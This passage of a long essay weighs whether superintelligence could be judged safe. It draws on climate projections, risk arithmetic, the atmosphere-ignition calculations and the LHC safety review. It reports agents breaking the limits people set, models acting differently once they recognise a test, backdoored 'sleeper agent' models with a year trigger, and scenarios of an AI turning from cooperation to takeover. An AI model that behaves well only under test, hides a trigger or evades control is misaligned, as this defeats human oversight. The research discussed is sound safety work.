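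These incidents are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably keep agents within the limits people set. They happened at more than one company, so one firm's mistakes can't explain them all. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems want power, because most of the agents seem to have been trying to complete or score well on an assigned task. Even so, a far more capable system could do great damage while pursuing an equally ordinary task.

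The incidents also can't be used to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counted 19 published cases by mid-October. Nineteen failures in a thousand long tasks would be alarming, but nineteen in a billion might be better than a human workforce. The count also depends on how hard companies look and what they choose to publish, so a rise could reflect better monitoring. Climate scientists avoid this problem by recording temperatures on ordinary days as well as during heatwaves. AI companies could similarly publish the results of random checks on their agents' work, along with the number of tasks checked.

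### Systems that recognise a test

The number of trials in a test is known, but AI systems can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

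There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

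Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Researchers would see misbehaviour in 10% of tests if the system recognised none of them, but in only 0.5% if it recognised 95%. A developer who made the system better at recognising tests would see the same fall in misbehaviour as one who made it behave better. Running more tests wouldn't help if they all shared the features the system uses to recognise them.

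Temperature records contain measurement errors, as tests of AI systems do. Ships once measured sea temperature in buckets of water and later at their engine intakes, and scientists had to correct for the change. Researchers can find this bias by comparing two instruments in the same water, because measuring the ocean doesn't cool it. Comparing two tests of an AI system can miss a bias, because the system may recognise both tests and change its behaviour in the same way.

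Researchers can't correct test results simply by assuming that models behave worse in the real world than in tests. In the Claude incidents, models that thought they were in a simulation behaved worse than they should have in the real world. An agent that believes nothing is real can be careful if it thinks someone is grading its honesty, or reckless if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

One possible remedy is to directly change a model's belief that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, after which some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is a little like checking a thermometer against a second instrument, but it works only if researchers have found the right internal signs.

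### Stand-ins for the distant past

Climate models gained credibility from tests against the ice age and the Eocene, when temperatures differed greatly from today's but the physics was the same. AI researchers have several stand-ins for a system much more capable than current ones, but none has this advantage.

| Stand-in | What it shares with superintelligence | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman game players | Ability beyond any human, gained through training | Goals beyond a fixed rule book, and any way to affect the world |
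| Weak models supervising strong ones | A supervisor who is less able than the system it trains | Ability beyond human level, and usually any motive to deceive |
| Models trained to have a flaw | A fault that ordinary tests may miss | A natural origin for the fault, and the skill to hide it well |
| Human evolution | General intelligence produced by selection | A designer who can inspect the result and change course |

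Go programs have been superhuman for about a decade, long enough for researchers to look for weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a serious one in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an opponent that played badly by normal standards but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. It tricked KataGo into losing large groups of stones that encircled other stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, then learned to beat top programs in the same way without a computer's help.

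Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and newly trained opponents beat all of them. A system with very high average ability can still make crude mistakes. Such mistakes could help people stop a superintelligence if they needed to, but they would also worry anyone who had to rely on one. A Go program has no aims outside the board, so we can't tell from these results whether a superhuman system would turn against its makers.

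The experiments on supervision are closer to the real problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model label examples, then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the difference in ability survived:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak supervisor's score)/(strong model's normal score − weak supervisor's score)

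If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, and the student scores 75%, then the student has recovered half of the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student recovered about half, and a change to the training method raised that to nearly 80%. But the student recovered only about 10% when predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

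Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways the future could be harder than their experiments. Strong models may imitate human errors better than they imitate a small model's errors, and GPT-4 had already read a great deal of human writing about the tasks. Yang and colleagues found another problem in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024). When they gave the strong model conflicting aims, it behaved well in areas its weak supervisor understood but worse in areas the supervisor didn't. The effect grew with the gap in ability between the two models, as did failure rates in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues. The early optimism about language tasks probably doesn't extend to how models behave.

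Researchers can also build the fault into a model themselves, which has the advantage that they know it is there. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

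A later experiment had more hopeful results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit its grader's biases and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. These experiments can expose a bad detection method, much as the Eocene climate record exposed a flaw in CESM2. But a method that finds a planted fault may still miss one that arose unintentionally during training, especially in a system capable enough to predict what investigators look for.

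Human evolution is the only known case in which a selection process produced general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people came to want things that had only tended to accompany that spread, such as sweet food and sex. Once technology allowed it, they made contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. South Koreans are richer and better fed than almost anyone in history, yet average fewer than one child per woman.

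Human evolution is a suggestive case because it involves a change in circumstances, the same thing that makes superintelligence hard to test for. But it is a single case, and evolution couldn't examine a brain, notice a problem or try a different method. It is therefore better evidence that selection can produce unintended goals than that developers will fail to notice them. Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is also a poor guide to how suddenly AI might improve. For most of human history, nearly everything a person learned was lost at death, and progress accelerated sharply once culture could preserve it. AI training has no similar bottleneck left to remove.

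### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any of this evidence would apply to superintelligence. While no AI system can overpower humanity, they argue, developers can test systems, make mistakes and try again. Once a system can, a serious mistake would be final, so methods developed earlier have to work on the first attempt.

Their argument is stronger than the general warning that extrapolation is risky. The system in the second period could succeed in taking control, which no earlier system could do. An employee who has never been alone with the safe may have stolen nothing because he is honest or because he never had the chance, and the same two explanations fit the good conduct of systems that would have been caught. A more capable system would also differ from its predecessors in several ways at once, so a method could fail for reasons that nobody had seen in a weaker system.

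The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He objected that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn much about it before then. Christiano thought researchers could study many of the relevant failures in weaker systems and use those systems to help with the research.

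Others who expect gradual change add that the first system able to overpower people would probably be only a little more capable than the one before it. If so, developers would already have seen and corrected milder versions of most of its faults. On this view, one should expect incidents like those of 2026, which were worrying failures that people detected and survived.

Gradual change can still cross a threshold. In Schneider's cloud simulation, steady warming had little effect until the cloud suddenly broke up. A system's ability could likewise rise smoothly while its best strategy changed abruptly from cooperating to taking over. Fast progress also leaves less time for corrections. If a fix takes six months to develop, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 at the old rate of doubling every seven months, and by 2.8 if they double every four months.

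Christiano's distinction seems right, and Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing about the threshold than about how little we can learn from earlier evidence. How much of that evidence carries over past the threshold is partly an empirical question. Developers could predict each new model's rate of misbehaviour from earlier models, publish the prediction, and test the model in situations it can't recognise as tests. The gradual view would gain support if the predictions held for several generations, if small failures came before large ones, and if fixes found on weaker models kept working on stronger ones.

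The opposite pattern would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. A model family might behave well for years, then start to misbehave once a model judged that it had a realistic chance to escape control. A fix that had worked on four generations might fail on the fifth without warning. Researchers could stage such a chance as a test, but a system capable of taking over might well recognise the test, and earlier systems' success in it could not show what this system would do with a real chance.

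## From a conditional projection to a verdict of safety

Even a model of superintelligence that passed every test researchers could devise would give them only projections, such as the chance of catastrophe if three rival companies build these systems and nobody checks the systems' work. The Statement on Superintelligence, however, requires a consensus that development "will be done safely", which is a claim about every way developers might build them.

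### The two claims written out

A projection has this form:

P(outcome | s, M) = some number

The bar means "given", s is a scenario and M is a model. In Hausfather's runs, for example, the chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 is about 3%, given the Medium scenario and a simple climate model. A safety verdict looks different:

P(catastrophe | s) < L, for every scenario s that the rules would allow

L is the highest risk that society will accept. M doesn't appear in the second line because the catastrophe would happen in the world and not in a model. To get from projections to a verdict, someone has to add four things:

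- scenarios that cover everything the rules would allow
- a way to combine the scenarios, using either a probability for each or a rule that the worst one decides
- an estimate of how far to trust M
- a value for L

An invented example shows how much the first two matter. Suppose a model gives these results for a superintelligent system under different amounts of human checking:

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution to the total |
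|---|---|---|---|
| People check the work daily | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| People check it monthly | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Nobody checks it | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All three | 100% | – | 0.068% |

If L is 0.1%, the weighted total passes, but the system fails under a worst-case rule because of the last row. A government could remove that row by banning unchecked work, but only if developers obeyed the ban.

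The climate scenarios deliberately come without probabilities, so nobody could calculate a probability-weighted total from them alone. A worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which scenarios are allowed.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that events follow none of the three scenarios, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 10%. The total chance of catastrophe rises to about 0.27%, and the system fails on the weighted rule too. Omitting some possibilities does little harm to a climate projection, which applies only to its own scenario.

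For AI, it may be impossible to get from a conditional projection to a verdict of safety. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that nobody can reduce these futures to a manageable number of scenarios. In their view, researchers can judge how plausible such a future is but can't prove or disprove it. They direct this criticism at people who warn about extinction, and would prefer more attention to how AI already fits into society. But the same argument is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to declare superintelligence safe.

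### Why a warning needs less

One plausible scenario with a high chance of catastrophe can justify a warning about superintelligence, but a verdict of safety has to exclude all such scenarios. Similarly, a fire inspector who finds one locked exit has enough evidence to close a theatre, but has to check every exit, the alarms, the wiring and the number of people inside before certifying it as safe.

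Climate projections have mostly served as warnings. If the High scenario leads to about 3.3 °C of warming, governments have a reason to avoid it, and they would have the same reason even if the modelling teams had overlooked a worse scenario.

A warning still needs a plausible scenario and a model with some support, as the misuse of RCP8.5 shows. Otherwise anyone could block any project by describing a disaster. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no evidence threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for disaster are "very far from tiny", but that reply works only for someone who gives those claims some weight.

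The asymmetry also doesn't mean that superintelligence is dangerous. A theatre that nobody has inspected may be perfectly safe.

### Carbon budgets

Climate science has one product that resembles a safety verdict. A carbon budget is the total CO2 that the world can still emit and keep a stated chance of staying below a stated temperature. In simplified form:

budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − expected warming from other causes) ÷ warming per tonne of CO2

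Human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C by 2025, so a limit of 2 °C leaves 0.63 °C of further warming. If we ignore causes other than CO2 and use the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the remaining budget is 1,400 billion tonnes. But there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the true rate is above 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. A planner who wants an 83% chance of staying within the limit therefore has to use that higher rate, which reduces the budget to 1,000 billion tonnes.

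The IPCC's own budgets, published in 2021, allow for the other causes. They count from the start of 2020, in billions of tonnes of CO2:

| Chance of staying below the limit | Limit of 1.5 °C | Limit of 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 900 |

The world has emitted about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year since then, which has used up most of the budget in the 1.5 °C column. Larger or smaller cuts in other gases could change any of these figures by 220 billion tonnes or more.

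A carbon budget covers a vast number of futures, including ones nobody has written down, because the warming from CO2 depends almost entirely on the total emitted. A researcher can check a new scenario against the budget just by adding up its CO2 emissions. This solves most of the coverage problem, but it is possible only because researchers discovered and tested that physical regularity.

Governments set the temperature limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. It doesn't specify how certain the world should be of succeeding. The IPCC publishes carbon budgets for several probabilities of staying within each limit and leaves the choice to its readers. For 2 °C, the budget for a 50% chance is 450 billion tonnes of CO2 larger than the budget for an 83% chance, a difference of about eleven years of emissions.

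Even the strictest row leaves a 17% chance of failure, which nobody would accept if failure meant human extinction. That chance is more tolerable for a temperature limit because 2.1 °C of warming is only somewhat worse than 2 °C, and people could later remove some of the CO2.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is the nearest thing to a carbon budget for AI. It also requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. But nobody has an AI equivalent of the estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because, they say, no one knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. Better algorithms also make a model trained at the cap more capable every year. A cautious cap may still be sensible, but nobody could say whether it gives a 50% or an 83% chance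 of avoiding catastrophe.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 100 if it did:

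P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The real risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would barely change if the developers refined their calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the risk would be one in 1,000 if the argument failed. The total risk is still just over one in a million.

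One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical research which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all scrutinised them as closely as the top journals do. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true rate of serious errors must be higher. High stakes don't prevent mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

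Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The Castle Bravo designers understood the theory but had an inadequate model. For superintelligence, even the theory is in doubt. If we generously give the three factors probabilities of 90%, 80% and 99%, the argument has a 71% chance of being sound. If the risk is one in 100 when the argument is unsound, the total risk is at least one in 350, however small the calculated risk.

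The same correction hardly affects most climate projections. Suppose the model behind the 3% chance of reaching 4 °C under Medium has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and that the chance of reaching 4 °C would then be 50%. The corrected figure is about 3.5%. An imperfect model can therefore still give a quite useful projection, whereas a claim of one in a billion needs an argument that is almost certainly right. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Lisa Randall making a similar point, that a prediction of low risk means nothing if its assumptions are much more uncertain than the prediction.

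Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can, in general, overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, nearly every other value is higher. For people who are almost certain of doom, the correction lowers the estimate instead. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. If the argument for that figure had a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 20%, the overall estimate would fall to 92%.

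A more worrying objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nothing could ever count as safe. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million, which lowers the risk in the main example to about one in 90 million. This requires the arguments to be independent, and if a tenth of the possible flaws affect both, the risk rises to about one in a million. Two safety arguments for the same AI system could easily share a flaw, for example if both relied on tests that the system could recognise as tests.

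The method allows everyday actions, such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove they won't end the world. There is no plausible account of how dropping a pencil could do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. Superintelligence is different because many researchers have described ways it could cause a catastrophe, even if they disagree about how likely those are.

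### What a clean test record can show

Developers might prefer to skip the argument and test the system. If it fails a fraction p of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This drops to 5% when n × p is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

no failures in n trials → failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, testers need three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

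Three million trials would be impossible for most medicines but not for software, so the number of trials is the smallest of the problems for AI. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Copies of one system share the same weights, so a flaw that appears only in an unusual situation might not show up in any of three million similar tests. And a system that can tell when it is being tested might pass them all and still misbehave in real use.

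Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a system that did a billion tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day.

Testers can't measure the risk of catastrophe by running trials that could cause one, because they could fail only once. Instead, they have to count less serious events, such as attempts to switch off monitoring, and estimate how often these would lead to catastrophe. Suppose three million trials without an attempt put the rate of attempts below one in a million, and experts guess that one attempt in 1,000 would lead to catastrophe. The estimated risk is then below one catastrophe per billion tasks, so if the AI performed a billion tasks a day, the tests could not rule out a catastrophe on the first day. The true risk might be far lower, but the developers would need evidence beyond the test results to show it.

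### The UN panel on scientific guarantees

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. UN News' *The science is here* (2026) listed this among the panel's main warnings. The report is probably the most official answer so far to whether anyone can give a verdict of safety for today's AI agents. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and its 40 members come from every region.

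Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in the United Nations press release that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. That claim is his own and is broader than the report's sentence about guarantees, which covers only whether agents follow instructions.

The absence of a guarantee is weak evidence of danger. Scientists can't guarantee that a particular aircraft will land safely, but people board it because the risk is known and very low. The panel's other findings are stronger evidence against a verdict of safety. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and it lists three unsolved problems: making sure that agents behave as intended, that they don't deceive their evaluators, and that they stay controllable as they become more capable. A developer would need at least partial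 solutions to all three to put a convincing upper limit on the risk.

The panel adds that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the results companies choose to share. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it. In their formula, this tendency increases the chance that a company's safety argument is flawed.

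Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late. The United Nations panel calls this dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and recommends harder tests, better methods for looking inside models, and monitoring systems after release. These would improve the estimates, though monitoring after release helps only with failures that people survive.

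### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Hinton gives 10–20% but, according to Axios, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates also refer to different events, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

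Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid without having seen one hit, because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory for AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

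After months of discussion in a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a good track record can't settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates the probability of rare disasters could therefore have an excellent record.

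*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgment. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. The engineers were right, although they had no large statistical trials to cite. The paper argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, decision-makers have to use whatever estimates they have.

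The engineers, though, had evidence of a kind that AI forecasters lack, because they had examined seals from earlier flights and found damage. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like 10% is not a measurement, and a government that quotes it as one is misleading people. But their argument applies just as much to low figures, and a safety verdict needs a figure closer to one in a million. If their argument is correct, such figures can't support either a ban or a claim that superintelligence would be safe.

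They also make a political argument that doesn't depend on the quality of forecasts. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a ban. However, a company that builds superintelligence also acts on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough, and everyone else bears the consequences if the company is wrong.

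By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on what society should do without a reliable numerical estimate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative but expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which would slow its effects. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

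A safety verdict should account for resilience. If a system had a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic and defences stopped 99 attempts in 100, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.1%. Testing the system alone would not show how well the defences work. Kapoor and colleagues' argument seems stronger for cyberattacks, where defenders can learn from each incident, than for a superintelligence that might look for a weakness nobody had noticed.

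### Uncertainty is not safety

Cowen, by contrast, concluded from the same uncertainty that society should "take the plunge". In a 2023 blog post, he argued that nobody had foreseen the effects of fire or the printing press, and that every specific future for AI is a distant possibility. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) replies to that post. The fallacy in its title is concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

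Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates. One is that things rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume a low risk without strong evidence otherwise. But the estimate depends on what we compare AI with. None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

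Another version is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander compares this to reasoning about a giant alien spaceship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or kill us, and thinking of other harmless motives doesn't make it less likely that they want to kill us.

The third is that an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander writes that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

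These replies are convincing, and they apply directly to a safety verdict, which needs evidence of its own. Alexander's advice on choosing a probability is weaker. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person could be equally uncertain whether AI will cause extinction, a lasting loss of human control or neither, and these can't all have a probability of 50%. The probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is the mistake he finds in the spaceship argument. The IPCC's rule against calling an unknown "about as likely as not" is better here. Alexander's own estimate for extinction is 33%, which he bases on long thought and not on the 50% rule.

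Cowen also argued that it is easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how millions of people might adapt, so a person who spends years imagining futures may become too pessimistic. This is a good reason to doubt a high estimate of the risk, but it can't show that the risk is below a strict limit.

### Who has to prove what

If nobody can give a reliable number, the outcome depends on the default. The Statement makes prohibition the default and leaves it to others to show that it should end. Scher and colleagues defend this with a fairly modest claim about risk. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that accepting such a risk would be inconsistent with how society treats other risks. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions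 of times fewer people. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for this one.

Other supporters claim much more. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both predict that superintelligence built with current methods would cause extinction. The case for putting the burden on developers is stronger without that projection, because it needs only a plausible danger and very high stakes.

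The *Challenger* launch shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on those who claim danger. Managers at the company that made the boosters later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The engineers' evidence about cold seals was suggestive but incomplete. It didn't prove the launch was dangerous, but it would have been enough to stop the launch if proof of safety had been required.

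Critics of the ban reply that prohibition has risks too. According to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), AI companies ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause, and a Western ban would just move the research to China, rogue states or criminals. On this view, the right comparison is between superintelligence built openly and superintelligence built by someone worse. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months, so they propose a global agreement with inspections of AI chips. The disagreement is largely about whether such an agreement could work, which depends more on politics than on AI.

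Mindplex adds that only a "good" superintelligence can protect people from a bad one. But this assumes that developers can build a good one and know they have, which the safety verdict was supposed to establish.

The limit on acceptable extinction risk also depends on the benefits expected from superintelligence. In an example from Ord and colleagues about a particle collider, society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, that allows a one in 8.2 million chance of extinction. Someone who expects great benefits from superintelligence could defend a much looser limit. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths, about as many as would be expected from a 0.7% chance of extinction. This second limit is about 60,000 times the first. Anyone who also counts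 future generations would want a far stricter one. No experiment can decide between these limits, so governments and the public would have to choose, as governments did with 2 °C.

A final objection is that the Statement requires the impossible, because nobody can show that a machine is safe before it exists. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared worries about future AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets later became extremely reliable, but engineers had to build them first. If superintelligence is similar, the condition for lifting the ban can never be met, so the ban is permanent.

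The objection has some force, because the Statement doesn't say what evidence would be enough. But the objection also implies that developers wouldn't know whether their system was safe when they switched it on. Jet engineers could accept that uncertainty because they ran early engines on test stands, and a failure in flight killed at most the people on the aircraft and anyone beneath it. Regulators have approved some things that nobody could test in full, such as nuclear waste repositories, so the lack of a complete test doesn't always rule out a judgment about safety.

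A compromise would be to let developers build more capable systems in small steps, with a separate safety verdict before each one. Each verdict would cover fewer unknowns. But the risk allowed at each step would have to be lower than the risk allowed overall, because the risks accumulate. Twenty steps with a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe at each add up to about 2%.

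## Safety judgments made without a full-scale test

Physicists and engineers have occasionally had to judge whether something was safe before anyone could try it. The best-documented cases concern the first nuclear bombs, a particle collider and underground stores for nuclear waste. For the bombs and the collider, the worst outcome people feared was the end of life on Earth. AI companies have begun to write similar safety arguments for their newest models, though not yet for a superintelligence.

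### Setting the air on fire

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might make the atmosphere burn. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they react with each other. If a bomb heated some air enough to start these reactions, the energy they released might start the same reactions in the air nearby, and they might spread around the planet.

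Such a fire can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists therefore worked out a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. Three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 Los Alamos report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". The safety factor shrank as the air got hotter but was still about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

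The margin of 1.6 already included deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the scientists assumed a reaction every time two of them touched. Without such assumptions, the margin would seem thin, given that the designers of Castle Bravo underestimated their bomb's yield by a factor of between two and four eight years later. No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature, either. It would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram.

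The scientists still cautioned that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they asked for more work. By then the first bombs had exploded, so the decision to test one in July 1945 had relied on earlier versions of the calculation. James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched that test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The argument was strong because it relied mostly on the properties of air. The scientists had to predict only how much energy a bomb could put into the air and how fast the air would lose it, not exactly how the bomb would work. Their conclusion therefore also covered bombs that nobody had designed yet, much as a carbon budget covers emissions paths that nobody has specified.

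### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared it might produce a tiny black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. Most physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly, but nobody has observed this. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the collider, explains that a 2003 safety report relied on evaporation. A 2008 safety report relied mainly on cosmic rays instead.

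Cosmic rays are particles from space that hit the Earth all the time, some of them with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated how many had hit the planet with at least the energy of an LHC collision:

hits = rate per square centimetre × area of the Earth × age of the Earth

Cosmic rays that produce collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's hit each square centimetre of the Earth 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> times per second. Over the Earth's area of 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres and its age of 4.5 billion years, that makes over 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> collisions. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10<sup>17</sup>. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced as many collisions as the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times over on Earth, and about a billion times over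 on the Sun.

This is a much better record than any test programme could provide, but it does not cover every case. A cosmic ray arrives at nearly the speed of light, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might fly through the Earth. The LHC's two beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case, so the Earth's survival shows that charged ones are harmless. A neutral one created by a cosmic ray might pass through, and then the Earth's survival would not be evidence that a slow neutral one is safe.

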